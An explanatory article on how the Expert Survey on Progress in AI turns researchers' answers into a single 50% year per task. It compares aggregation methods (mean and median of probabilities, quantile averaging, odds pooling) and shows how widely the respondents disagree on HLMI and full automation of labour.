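# Expert Estimates of When AI Tasks Become Feasible: The 50% Year and the Disagreement Behind It

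## How a survey turns many answers into one year per task

Since 2016 Katja Grace and her collaborators have been asking people who publish research on artificial intelligence (AI) when machines will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. For each task they combine a few hundred answers into one year, by which the respondents as a group give the task a 50% chance of being feasible for AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on the 2023 round by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the 50% year moved 1.0 year earlier on average for the 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

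The 1.0 is an average of 32 differences, some of which point the other way, so it doesn't mean that AI researchers now expect everything a year sooner. Each difference comes from subtracting one estimated year from another, and each of those years is calculated from many people's guesses. To interpret the number, a reader has to know whose guesses these are, what "feasible" meant in the question, and how the guesses are turned into a year.

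### Who answers

The series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, and has led all four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, she says the questions are almost entirely identical from round to round, apart from some new questions and small edits to keep task descriptions accurate. Comparing results across rounds depends on this consistency.

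The team writes to everyone who published at certain venues in the preceding year and whose email address it can find. Through 2022 it used two venues. In the 2022 round these were NeurIPS and ICML, both large machine-learning conferences, and the team wrote to only a random half of the researchers because another survey was using the other half. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR).

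Surveying a wider pool could by itself have changed the forecasts, so Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents from the two old venues with those from the four new ones. The two groups' 50% years differed by about 0.6 years or less for 30 of the 32 repeated tasks. The largest gap was 4.5 years, for beating professional game testers at all Atari games.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team found 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and that 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. Respondents received $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, because a pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate. Earlier rounds were smaller. The 2022 round had 738 respondents, and 259 people answered the 2016 round's question about machines outperforming humans at every task.

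The 2024 survey round began in December of that year, but its results came out only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, 2,052 people responded to 19,874 invitations, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

The "experts" here are published authors, mostly not famous ones, and they lean towards academia. When Grace and colleagues looked up samples of respondents and non-respondents in 2023, people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the invited population overall. Portfolio reports that the 2024 team suspects researchers at the leading AI companies are also underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the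 venues from which the team draws its names. Grace and colleagues also point out that their respondents know AI research but don't necessarily know how to forecast it.

### What they estimate

In 2023 the list had 39 tasks, the 32 old ones plus seven new ones. Some examples, slightly shortened:

- fold laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing store
- write a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors
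- perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for students
- download an existing open-source language model and fine-tune it so that it improves on a benchmark, given only a one-sentence instruction
- install the electrical wiring in a new home, again from a one-sentence instruction plus whatever information a human electrician would get

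Understanding a forecast requires the full wording of the task. The charts label one task as beating humans at Go, which AI had done before the first survey, so the forecast will seem absurd to someone who knows only the label. Respondents were given a harder task, which was to defeat the best players after training on only as many games as those players have played. The description puts this at perhaps 50,000 games in a top player's life, compared with perhaps a hundred million for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

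Grace and colleagues count a task as "feasible" if at least one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year if it chose to. They told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. This is a lower bar than a product, or even a demonstration. If a leading laboratory could build a laundry-folding robot within ten months but spends the money on something else, laundry folding is still feasible, though people outside the laboratory may not know it. The 50% year for a task is therefore not a forecast of when the public will see a machine do it or when shops will buy one.

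### From three guesses to a curve

No respondent sees the whole list. Each gets four tasks at random, which in 2023 produced around 250 answers per task.

Each answer consists of three pairs of a year and a probability. The team randomly assigns half the respondents to each of two formats and keeps each person in the same format throughout to avoid confusion. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take for the task to have each chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years format, they see three horizons, normally 10, 20 and 50 years from the survey date, and estimate the probability that the task will be feasible by each one.

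Suppose someone in the fixed-probabilities format answers 3, 8 and 30 years in October 2023. The three pairs are then 10% by 2026, 50% by 2031 and 90% by 2053. Someone in the fixed-years format might answer 20% by 2033, 45% by 2043 and 80% by 2073. The second person hasn't named a 50% year. It must lie between 2043 and 2073, but where depends on how one joins the points.

Fixed-years questions tend to produce later estimates than the other format. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the 2023 report, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they do not know which format is more accurate, and they combine the two with equal weight.

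Before calculating anything, the team discards answers in which the probability falls over time, because the chance that something has become feasible by 2043 cannot be lower than the chance by 2033. It also drops incomplete answers and those without usable numbers. In 2023 these filters removed at most 1,356 of 17,793 answers to the timing questions, or about 8%. Where someone wrote "2033" in a box meant for a number of years, the team changed it to 10.

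Each answer gives only three points, so the team estimates the probability for every other year by fitting a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. Its density t years after the survey is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ), where k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches or squeezes it along the time axis. Adding up the density from the day of the survey to year t gives the probability that the task has become feasible by then. This cumulative curve starts at zero, never falls, and climbs towards 100%. The team chooses k and θ so that it passes as close as possible to the respondent's three points. The fit is usually slightly off because only two numbers can be adjusted to match three points.

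A person's 50% year is the year at which their fitted curve reaches 50%. Even in the fixed-probabilities format, it can differ somewhat from the year they wrote down. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement, and a different family of curves would give somewhat different years.

### From many curves to one year

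At this stage each task has around 250 curves. The team averages them vertically: it takes a calendar year, reads off every respondent's probability for that year, computes the ordinary mean, and then does the same for the next year, and the next. Statisticians call this a linear opinion pool. If F₁(t), F₂(t), …, F_N(t) are the fitted curves of N respondents, the averaged curve is

F̄(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

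and the published 50% year is the year t at which F̄(t) = 0.5.

A small example shows what this does. Imagine three respondents, Ana, Ben and Carl, whose fitted curves give these probabilities (in per cent) that some task has become feasible:

| By the year | Ana | Ben | Carl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50 | 10 | 1 | about 20 |
| 2040 | 90 | 50 | 5 | about 48 |
| 2050 | 99 | 80 | 20 | about 66 |
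| 2060 | 100 | 95 | 50 | about 82 |

The average is just below 50% in 2040 and well above it in 2050. A straight line between those two points crosses 50% in about 2041, which is the year the survey would publish. Ana's own 50% year is 2030, Ben's is 2040 and Carl's is 2060.

The procedure averaged the three people's probabilities for each year. For 2041, Ana's probability is about 91%, Ben's about 53% and Carl's about 7%. The mean is about 50%, so 2041 is the published 50% year. Averaging their personal 50% years would have given 2043, and taking the middle one would have given 2040. Without Ben, whose probability happens to be near the mean, the other two would still produce a 50% year of about 2042, though neither of them thinks the chance is anywhere near even at that date.

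One practical merit of averaging probabilities is that it can still give a usable 50% year when somebody answers "never". Suppose Carl does so for all three probabilities. His curve is then zero in every relevant year, the averages become about 47% in 2040 and 60% in 2050, and the 50% year moves from 2041 to somewhere between 2042 and 2043. Averaging dates would not give a usable result. In 2023 Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100,000,000 years, and one such entry among three would put the mean date more than 33 million years away. They found that the exact size of this number made no difference to their results.

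For 33 of the 39 tasks in 2023, the averaged curve reached 50% within ten years. The preprint lists the other six with their horizons. Replicating a machine-learning paper and working out the equations that govern a virtual world both came in at 12 years, wiring a house at 17, researching and writing a machine-learning paper at 19, and proving publishable theorems at 22. Solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics came last at 27 years, which means a 50% year of 2050. (In the preprint Grace and colleagues wrote that all but four tasks fell within ten years, and then listed six; they corrected the count in the journal version.)

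### Two questions outside the task list

Besides the 39 tasks, the survey has two questions about machines overtaking people at everything, and most of its best-known dates come from these. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines working without human help can beat people at every task, on both quality and cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same test to whole occupations: for each one, it must be possible to build machines that do the job better than people and for less money. Both definitions exclude cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and concern feasibility rather than adoption.

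The team asks about HLMI and FAOL separately from the tasks, and asks different people about each. In 2023 it analysed 1,714 answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. Those who got the HLMI question were told to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Those who got the FAOL question received no such instruction, and first estimated when machines could take over four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They also named an occupation they thought would be among the last that machines could take over. In the fixed-years format, the HLMI question uses horizons of 10, 20 and 40 years, while the task questions use 10, 20 and 50. The difference began as a mistake in an early round, and the team has kept it for consistency.

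The same calculation, which fits a gamma curve to each respondent's answers and then averages the curves, gave 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL in 2023. The 1.0-year figure covers only the 32 repeated tasks, so it excludes both HLMI and FAOL. The 2023 report also gives a 13-year shift for HLMI.

The HLMI question also shows that a published year depends partly on how the answers are processed. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put the 50% year for HLMI at 2059. The 2023 report gives 2060 for the same survey, because the team had made small changes to its code and improved its data cleaning.

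## Theory: why the 50% point is used and what it cannot carry

The 50% year is one point on the averaged curve, and a survey team could just as well publish the 25% year or the mean date. Grace and colleagues explain how they combine individual answers into a curve, but they don't say there why they read it at 50%. Any case for the choice is therefore a reconstruction, though not a difficult one, because most of it follows from the shape of the answers.

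### Why the middle and not the mean

When people estimate when something will happen, the earliest sensible answer is "now", but the latest can be thousands of years away, or never. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey in which respondents picked a year between 2012 and 5000 or ticked a box for "never". When they named the year by which the survey's version of HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The paper attributes this difference to outliers, which are possible towards "later" but not towards "earlier".

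The 2023 survey has a more extreme case. In the raw answers Adamczewski lists from people asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL, the median was 70 years and the mean was 784,000 years. With each "never" counted as 100 million years, eight such answers in a thousand are enough to produce a mean that large.

The same problem arises with a single person's estimate. Suppose someone thinks a task will probably become feasible in the 2030s but gives a 5% chance that it never will. Their estimate has no finite mean date, because "never" counts as an infinitely late date. It still has a 50% year, as does any estimate that gives "never" a probability below 50%.

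The 50% year is also the best single guess for someone who pays the same price for every year by which they miss, whether early or late. Let F be their cumulative curve and m the year they name, and suppose they consider naming a slightly later year, m + δ. If the task becomes feasible before m, which has probability F(m), their error grows by δ. If it becomes feasible later, it shrinks by δ. For small δ, the expected change is

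δ · F(m) − δ · [1 − F(m)]

This is negative while F(m) is below ½ and positive once F(m) is above ½, so moving m later helps until F(m) = ½ and hurts after that. The best m is therefore where F(m) = ½. The argument still holds if "never" has some probability, because "never" counts as later than every year.

That justification depends on a year of error doing equal harm in either direction. A government might suffer three times as much from a year of being unprepared as from a year of having prepared too soon. The first term then becomes 3δ · F(m), and the two terms are equal when F(m) = ¼. The averaged curve for Ana, Ben and Carl, the three imaginary respondents, reaches 25% in about 2032 and 50% in about 2041. That government should therefore plan for about 2032, a date it could not work out from the 50% year alone.

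The 50% year is also used because most readers understand "as likely as not", while few have a feel for a 90% year. Another reason is that the middle of a fitted curve is its most trustworthy part. Adamczewski looked at fixed-probabilities answers where the gamma curve fits two of a respondent's three points but misses the third badly. The missed point is always the 10% or the 90% point. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which analyses a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, warns that a gamma curve always climbs towards 100%, so the fit assumes that the event will happen eventually, whatever the respondent thinks. In that survey, two ways of combining the curves gave nearly the same 50% year but different tails.

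### Three numbers that people call "the median"

"The median forecast" can mean any of the following:

- **The 50% point of the averaged curve.** This is the year that Grace and colleagues publish.
- **The median of the personal 50% years.** Line up the years at which each respondent's own curve reaches 50%, and take the middle one. The 2040 in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* is a number of this kind, since its respondents named their own 50% years.
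- **The 50% point of the median curve.** For each calendar year take the middle respondent's probability, draw a curve through those values, and find where it reaches 50%.

The median of the personal 50% years is the same year as the 50% point of the median curve if the number of respondents is odd and every personal curve is continuous and strictly increasing. Gamma curves meet the second condition from the survey date onwards.

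Suppose N = 2k + 1 respondents have curves F₁, …, F_N. Each curve rises from 0 towards 1 without jumps or flat stretches, so respondent i has exactly one 50% year, mᵢ. Let m be the median of these years.

At least k + 1 respondents have mᵢ ≤ m, so their curves have reached 50% by year m and Fᵢ(m) ≥ ½ for each of them. Likewise, at least k + 1 respondents have mᵢ ≥ m, so Fᵢ(m) ≤ ½ for each of them. When the N probabilities Fᵢ(m) are sorted, the middle one is number k + 1 from either end. Since at least k + 1 of the values are ½ or more and at least k + 1 are ½ or less, the middle one must equal ½, so the median curve passes through 50% at m. It does so only there, because every respondent's probability rises between any two years, and so the middle probability rises too.

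The same result holds at 10%, 90% or any other probability, so taking medians of probabilities and taking medians of years produce the same curve. Adamczewski used this equality in his analysis and wrote that it was probably a theorem, though he hadn't written down or looked up a proof. Hora and colleagues (2013) had already shown in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* that it holds under certain conditions.

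With an even number of respondents, the median of the personal 50% years can differ from the year when the median probability reaches 50%, because the usual convention averages the two middle values. Without Ben, the median of Ana's and Carl's 50% years, 2030 and 2060, is 2045, but the median of their probabilities is the averaged curve, which reaches 50% in about 2042. With 250 respondents, the two middle values are usually so close that this makes no difference, but it makes a large difference when no one's answer is near the middle.

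The averaged curve can reach 50% in a very different year from the median. For Ana, Ben and Carl the gap is small, 2041 against 2040. But suppose three of five respondents give the same answers for a task: 50% by 2035, 80% by 2055 and 85% by 2060. The other two think the task is practically impossible this century. The median of the personal 50% years is 2035, and the median curve also reaches 50% that year. The averaged curve is only at 30% in 2035 because it includes the two near-zero answers. It reaches 48% in 2055 and 51% in 2060, so the published 50% year would be about 2058.

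So "the median researcher expects this by 2035" and "researchers give this a 50% chance by 2058" are both correct summaries of the same five answers. The averaged curve can also reach 50% before the median researcher's 50% year. If the two dissenters were instead certain that the task would be feasible by 2030, the average would reach 50% as soon as the other three put the chance at 17%.

Real surveys show such gaps, though often away from the 50% point. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public on when AI systems will have subjective experience. The mean probability for 2030 was about 25% and the median about 10%, but for 2050 they were 52% and 50%.

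### Other ways to combine the curves

Besides averaging probabilities or taking medians, a survey team could average years. This method, quantile averaging, takes the mean of Fᵢ⁻¹(p), the year at which respondent i's curve reaches probability p, separately for each p. The team could also combine odds, F / (1 − F), which are 1 for a probability of 50% and 9 for 90%. Multiplying all N respondents' odds and taking the N-th root gives the geometric mean of odds, O(t), which converts back into a probability as O(t) / [1 + O(t)].

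Applied to Ana, Ben and Carl, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Formula | 50% year | 50% year if Carl answers "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | F̄(t) = (1/N) · Σ Fᵢ(t) | about 2041 | 2042 to 2043 |
| Median of probabilities | middle value of F₁(t), …, F_N(t) | 2040 | 2040 |
| Mean of years | Q̄(p) = (1/N) · Σ Fᵢ⁻¹(p) | about 2043 | none |
| Geometric mean of odds | O(t) = [Π Fᵢ(t) / (1 − Fᵢ(t))]^(1/N) | 2041 to 2042 | none |

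The mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds are both special cases of a formula in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011): h(G(t)) = Σ wᵢ · h(Fᵢ(t)). Here G is the combined curve, the Fᵢ are the individual curves, the wᵢ are weights, and h is any continuous function that always rises or always falls. With equal weights, h(x) = x gives the mean of probabilities and h(x) = log[x / (1 − x)] gives the geometric mean of odds.

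Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, prove that averaging quantiles gives the same mean date as averaging probabilities but a lower variance, and so a narrower curve. They also tested both methods on professional forecasts of US economic growth and inflation. Averaging quantiles did better, whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident.

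When forecasters disagree, averaging their quantiles can give a much narrower distribution than averaging their probabilities. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) has an example with two normal (bell-shaped) distributions. If its unit is a decade, one forecaster expects the event in 10 years with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, and the other expects it in 30 years with a standard deviation of 5 years. Averaging their probabilities with equal weight gives two humps and a standard deviation of nearly 11 years. Averaging their quantiles gives a single hump centred on 20 years with a standard deviation of 3.75 years. This second forecast puts a fairly high probability on dates near 20 years, even though the first forecaster thinks a date that late is almost impossible and the other thinks a date that early is unlikely.

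This looks like a poor way to report a disagreement, and there is evidence that it can also be a poor way to forecast. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* examined data from 49 studies in which experts gave quantiles. In 28 of them, a test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the quantile average was statistically accurate. For AI timelines, "never" is again the more basic obstacle, because Adamczewski found that averaging years would push every probability of the event essentially infinitely far into the future.

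The geometric mean of odds is appealing because it responds more to strong opinions than the ordinary average does. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% with 10% and 0.1% with 10%. One forecast is ten times lower in the second pair, but the ordinary average only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes a similar point about logarithmic pooling, which is equivalent for yes-or-no questions, and adds that this method typically outperforms ordinary averaging on real data.

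The weakness is that one person can determine the combined forecast. By 2060 Ana's probability is 100%, so her odds are infinite, and the combined forecast is 100% whatever Ben and Carl answer, unless one of them answers 0%. In that case the formula multiplies infinity by zero and has no value. Many respondents in the survey do answer 0% or 100%, and for nearly every year that Adamczewski might have considered, many of the fitted curves are too close to 0% or 100% for the rule to work. One could replace every 0% with a small number, but 1% and 0.1% are equally reasonable choices and give very different results.

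That left him with the mean and the median of probabilities. He chose the median, but described his confidence that this was an improvement as "very low".

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) also gives a positive argument for averaging probabilities. It shows that an averaged curve always scores better than its members do on average, by exactly the amount of their disagreement. This holds for a large family of scoring rules. In the simplest, the penalty for a given year is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the task is feasible by then and 0 if not. Suppose the task becomes feasible by 2041, for which Ana gave 91%, Ben 53% and Carl 7%. Their penalties are about 0.01, 0.22 and 0.86, an average of 0.36, while the penalty for the averaged forecast of 50% is 0.25. The difference, 0.12 when calculated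 from unrounded figures, is the variance of the three probabilities, and it would have been the same if the task had not become feasible.

Someone choosing between the averaged curve and a randomly chosen respondent's curve should therefore take the averaged one. Krüger also shows that, on this family of measures, no other combined curve is closer, on average, to the individual curves. Neither result proves that the averaged curve will be more accurate than the median curve.

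### Does averaging make the group look too unsure?

A forecaster is calibrated if things they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The average of differing calibrated forecasts is not itself calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting proved this for yes-or-no events in 2010, and a year later Gneiting and Ranjan extended it to whole curves. The average is underconfident, meaning that it spreads its probability too widely.

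An invented case shows why. An event has a 50% chance, and two advisers each get a separate, independent clue that is right 80% of the time. When both clues point to "yes", each adviser correctly says 80%, and the average is 80%. But someone who saw both clues would multiply the odds, 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, and say 94%. So when the average is 80%, the event actually happens 94% of the time. (The geometric mean of odds also gives 80% here, so switching to that rule doesn't cure the problem.)

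The proof for curves uses the height of a forecaster's curve at the moment the event happens. Over many events, a calibrated forecaster's heights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. The height of the averaged curve is the average of the individual heights. Unless the forecasters always agree, their heights aren't perfectly correlated, so the average has a variance below 1/12. Events therefore land too often in the middle of the averaged curve and too rarely in its tails. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) restates this result for forecasts of when something will happen.

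Krüger finds that if the uncertainty in each individual forecast matches its actual accuracy, the average understates its own accuracy by twice the expected disagreement. Disagreement counts twice because it both widens the averaged curve and improves the curve's actual performance. Quantile averaging reduces the problem, but Krüger proves that it also turns calibrated forecasts into a miscalibrated one. Hora and colleagues find that the median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are calibrated and independent, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), another survey of experts, adopted their method.

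All of this assumes that forecasters are calibrated, and AI researchers may not be. If their individual curves are too narrow, a rule that widens them corrects an error. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this helps explain why simple averaging does so well in practice, where individual forecasts are often too narrow. Grace and colleagues note that when people give very different answers to the same question, only a limited number can be close to the truth. Narrow curves that are far apart would be hard to explain without overconfidence, but disagreement alone doesn't prove it, since a person can be far from the truth and still be suitably unsure.

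The advisers' clues were also independent. Researchers who publish at the same conferences have read many of the same papers and used the same chatbots, so when two of them say 80%, the second answer adds much less than a second clue would. Researchers also aren't equally knowledgeable. If one respondent in 250 has the right curve and nobody knows who it is, the correct forecast gives each curve a 1-in-250 chance of being right, which produces the averaged curve.

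The theorem implies that the survey's averaged curves would be too wide if the respondents were calibrated and disagreed with one another. The respondents' answers can't establish whether they are calibrated, so the theorem doesn't show that the curves are too wide. It also concerns only width, and gives no reason to move a 50% year earlier or later.

### What the averaged curve mixes together

An averaged curve can be wide because each respondent is unsure or because the respondents disagree. The law of total variance separates the two. Let respondent i's curve have mean date μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and let μ̄ be the average of the mean dates. The variance of the averaged curve is then

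(1/N) · Σ σᵢ² + (1/N) · Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The first term is the average uncertainty within respondents, and the second is the spread between them. In the example with two normal distributions, the forecasters' own variances average about 16 and the variance between their means is 100, all in squared years. About 86% of the width of the averaged curve comes from their disagreement. (Krüger generalises the formula to other measures of width.)

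Dates that might be infinite cause trouble here as well, but there is a version for any single year t that always works, even if somebody answers "never":

F̄(t) · [1 − F̄(t)] = (1/N) · Σ Fᵢ(t) · [1 − Fᵢ(t)] + (1/N) · Σ [Fᵢ(t) − F̄(t)]²

At the published 50% year, F̄(t) is ½ by definition, so the left-hand side is always 0.25. A reader who knows only that year can't tell how the 0.25 divides between the two terms on the right. If every respondent gives 50% for that year, the first term is 0.25 and the second is zero. If half of them say 0% and half say 100%, the first term is zero and the second is 0.25. For Ana, Ben and Carl in 2041, the terms are 0.13 and 0.12, so doubt and disagreement contribute about equally.

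Publishing more of the averaged curve doesn't help to distinguish uncertainty from disagreement. Suppose that on one panel of 100 people, everybody gives a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2070. On a second panel of 100, everybody is sure of the date to within a few months, but the dates differ. Ten members have dates up to 2030, another 40 between 2030 and 2040, another 40 between 2040 and 2070, and the last ten after 2070. Both panels have a 50% year of 2040, and if the second panel's dates within each period follow the first panel's curve, the two averaged curves are almost identical.

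Grace and colleagues also chart the years between the 25% and 75% points of the averaged curve, and in their caption they describe these intervals as aggregating the uncertainty that participants expressed. Here that interval would run from about 2034 to about 2059 for both panels, even though everyone on the confident panel expressed almost no uncertainty.

The two panels call for different responses from someone worried about 2030. On the unsure panel, every expert sees a one-in-ten risk that the task will be feasible by then. On the confident panel, ten experts are sure it will be and 90 think they are wrong, so the obvious next step is to ask the ten what they know. If the task still isn't feasible in 2036, everyone on the confident panel who gave an earlier date will have made a clear mistake, but nobody on the unsure panel will have.

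The median curve does differ between the two panels, but it is misleading. For the unsure panel, it matches the averaged curve. For the confident panel, it stays near 0% until about 2040 and then jumps to nearly 100%, because the middle respondent is sure of a date around then. Someone who saw only that curve would conclude that the experts agree on 2040, when their dates are spread over more than 40 years.

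Disagreement can also make the 50% year very sensitive to a single answer. Suppose that 51 of 101 respondents are certain a task will be feasible by 2032, and the other 50 rule it out before 2060. The averaged curve reaches 51/101, or 50.5%, in 2032, so that is the 50% year. If one of the 51 changes sides, the curve stays at 50/101, or 49.5%, from 2032 until 2060, and the 50% year becomes 2060 or later. One person has moved it by at least 28 years, and a journalist would report that experts had pushed back their forecast by decades. Using the median curve doesn't prevent this, because the person who changed sides held the middle position.

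This happens because the curve is almost flat where it crosses 50%. When one of N respondents switches from 100% to 0%, the averaged curve drops by 1/N. If it climbs at a rate of s per year around the crossing, the 50% year moves by roughly

1 / (N · s)

With 250 respondents, one such switch lowers the curve by 0.4 percentage points. This delays the 50% year by about a month if the curve is climbing by 5 points a year, but by two years if it is climbing by 0.2 points a year. Some curves in the survey do flatten out. Adamczewski's figures for FAOL, calculated by the original method, put the 50% year at 2110 and the 80% year at 2843.

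Adamczewski advises avoiding reducing the results to the 50% year where possible, and suggests giving two points on the combined curve, such as its 20% and 80% years. These would show when the curve is flat, as it is for FAOL. They wouldn't distinguish the unsure panel from the confident one, because the two combined curves are identical. To show that difference, he proposes a shaded band around the combined curve, containing the middle half of respondents' probabilities for each year. In 2040 the band would have no width for the unsure panel, where everyone says 50%, and would stretch from 0% to 100% for the confident panel.

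## Individual answers: how far apart the respondents are

For the real survey, a band of this kind would be wide. Adamczewski tabulates the 2023 answers on HLMI and FAOL as respondents typed them, before any curve-fitting. In the fixed-probabilities format, people gave these numbers of years:

| Question | Chance | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% | 2 | 5 | 20 | 41 |
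| HLMI | 50% | 7 | 20 | 50 | 1,310 |
| HLMI | 90% | 15 | 50 | 100 | 457,000 |
| FAOL | 10% | 10 | 40 | 100 | 508,000 |
| FAOL | 50% | 20 | 70 | 200 | 784,000 |
| FAOL | 90% | 35 | 100 | 500 | 1,010,000 |

About 70% of the answers lie between the 15th and 85th percentiles. For an even chance of HLMI, that range runs from 7 to 50 years (2030 to 2073). For FAOL, it runs from 20 to 200 years (2043 to 2223).

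The respondents disagree widely about when HLMI will be feasible. At least 15% of them are 90% sure it will be feasible by 2038, while at least another 15% think the chance won't reach 10% before 2043.

As with FAOL, a few answers of "never", each counted as 100 million years, can explain the largest HLMI mean. Four such answers among the 875 usable HLMI answers in this format would give a mean of 457,000 years, which matches the 90% row. In the 50% row, a single "never" would have pushed the mean above 114,000 years, so apparently nobody gave that answer. One answer of a million years could explain most of that row's mean of 1,310 years.

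In the fixed-years format no single answer can do this, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Those respondents gave the following probabilities, in per cent:

| Question | By the year | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2033 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 18 |
| HLMI | 2043 | 4 | 30 | 75 | 35 |
| HLMI | 2063 | 10 | 50 | 95 | 55 |
| FAOL | 2033 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
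| FAOL | 2043 | 0 | 2 | 30 | 12 |
| FAOL | 2073 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 25 |

Respondents gave FAOL by 2073 a mean probability of 25% and a median of 10%. The mean is higher because a minority gave high probabilities. At least 15% of respondents gave FAOL no chance within 50 years.

Respondents also disagree about single occupations. The median respondent gave a 50% probability that machines could take over the job of retail salesperson by 2043. The middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 90%, and the middle 70% ran from 10% to 98%.

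### Skewed answers and split answers

The answers to two questions can have equally wide ranges even if most respondents are near the middle on one question and almost no one is on the other. To distinguish these cases, Adamczewski takes each respondent's probability for a given year from their fitted curve and plots a histogram.

For FAOL, the histograms for 2040 and 2060 show a large majority of respondents at very low probabilities and a thin tail at high ones. In 2080 and 2100, responses form two big clusters, near 0 and near 1. By 2500 most respondents are nearly certain, but a sizeable minority still holds the average down. The HLMI histograms change in the same direction over time, but they are less skewed, and opinion doesn't split strongly in two in any year.

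The raw answers outside the fixed-years format also point to such a split. At least 15% of those respondents are 90% sure of FAOL by 2058, and at least 15% give it less than a 10% chance before 2123. For 2100, the first group's answers therefore imply a probability of at least 90%, and the second group's imply less than 10%. These raw answers are a useful check because people in the fixed-years format answered for no year later than 2073. Their probabilities for later years come from a fitted curve, which could itself create a split.

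The published 50% years therefore mean different things. For HLMI the year is 2047, and respondents near the middle of the group do believe that the chance reaches 50% around the middle of the century, though others put that point much earlier or much later.

The 50% year for FAOL, 2116, comes soon after the years in which the answers form two clusters. Respondents aren't quite as divided on FAOL as the imaginary confident panel, but 2116 is still closer to being the year when a majority are sure FAOL will have happened than the year when the typical respondent gives it a 50% chance. Most of the averaged curve's width around 2116 must come from disagreement between respondents.

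### Single tasks

Grace and colleagues don't report percentiles of individual answers for any of the 39 tasks. The bars on their task chart don't show the spread of those answers either, because they come from the averaged curve. AI Impacts has put the anonymised answers online, so anyone who processes them can calculate the spread.

The appendix does contain an indirect sign of it. For each repeated task, Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers to the 50% question in the fixed-probabilities format. They used Yuen's test, which compares averages after discarding the most extreme answers at both ends, and they give a confidence interval for each difference. The width of such an interval is roughly proportional to

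√(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the answers in the two rounds (allowing for the trimming), and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers. The team hands out tasks at random, so the numbers of answers are similar from task to task. A much wider interval therefore suggests that people gave more widely scattered years.

| Task | Confidence interval for the change, in years | Width |
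|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best humans | −0.6 to 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Translate as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation | −2.3 to 7.6 | 9.9 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition | −4.9 to 10.8 | 15.7 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | −7.4 to 7.2 | 14.6 |

Respondents seem to agree about Angry Birds, which has one of the ten earliest 50% years on the chart. Its interval is under two years wide, so the published year is probably close to what a typical respondent wrote.

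Translation is also among the ten earliest tasks, but its interval is nearly six times as wide. Perhaps some respondents thought machines could already do this in 2023, while others gave more weight to the requirement that it work for most types of text and for difficult languages such as Czech and Arabic.

The 50% year for publishable theorems was 22 years away, and some disagreement is natural for a task that distant. The Putnam competition is the most disputed of the four tasks. Its 50% year was less than ten years away, but its interval is slightly wider than the one for theorems. A reader who saw only the two 50% years would guess that researchers agreed much more about the Putnam.

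This is a crude substitute for real percentiles. The trimming removes the people who disagree most. The 2022 round also had fewer answers, so chance may have made some intervals too wide or too narrow.

### The band on the chart

The published charts of HLMI and FAOL show the averaged curve inside a narrow band labelled as a 95% confidence interval. This band is not the range that contains 95% of the experts' answers.

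*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 round by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, describes how the team calculated the band. A computer draws respondents at random from the sample, sometimes picking the same person more than once, and averages their curves. It repeats this 10,000 times. For each year, the band contains the middle 95% of those averages. The band shows how much the averaged curve might have moved if the team had heard from other researchers of the same sort.

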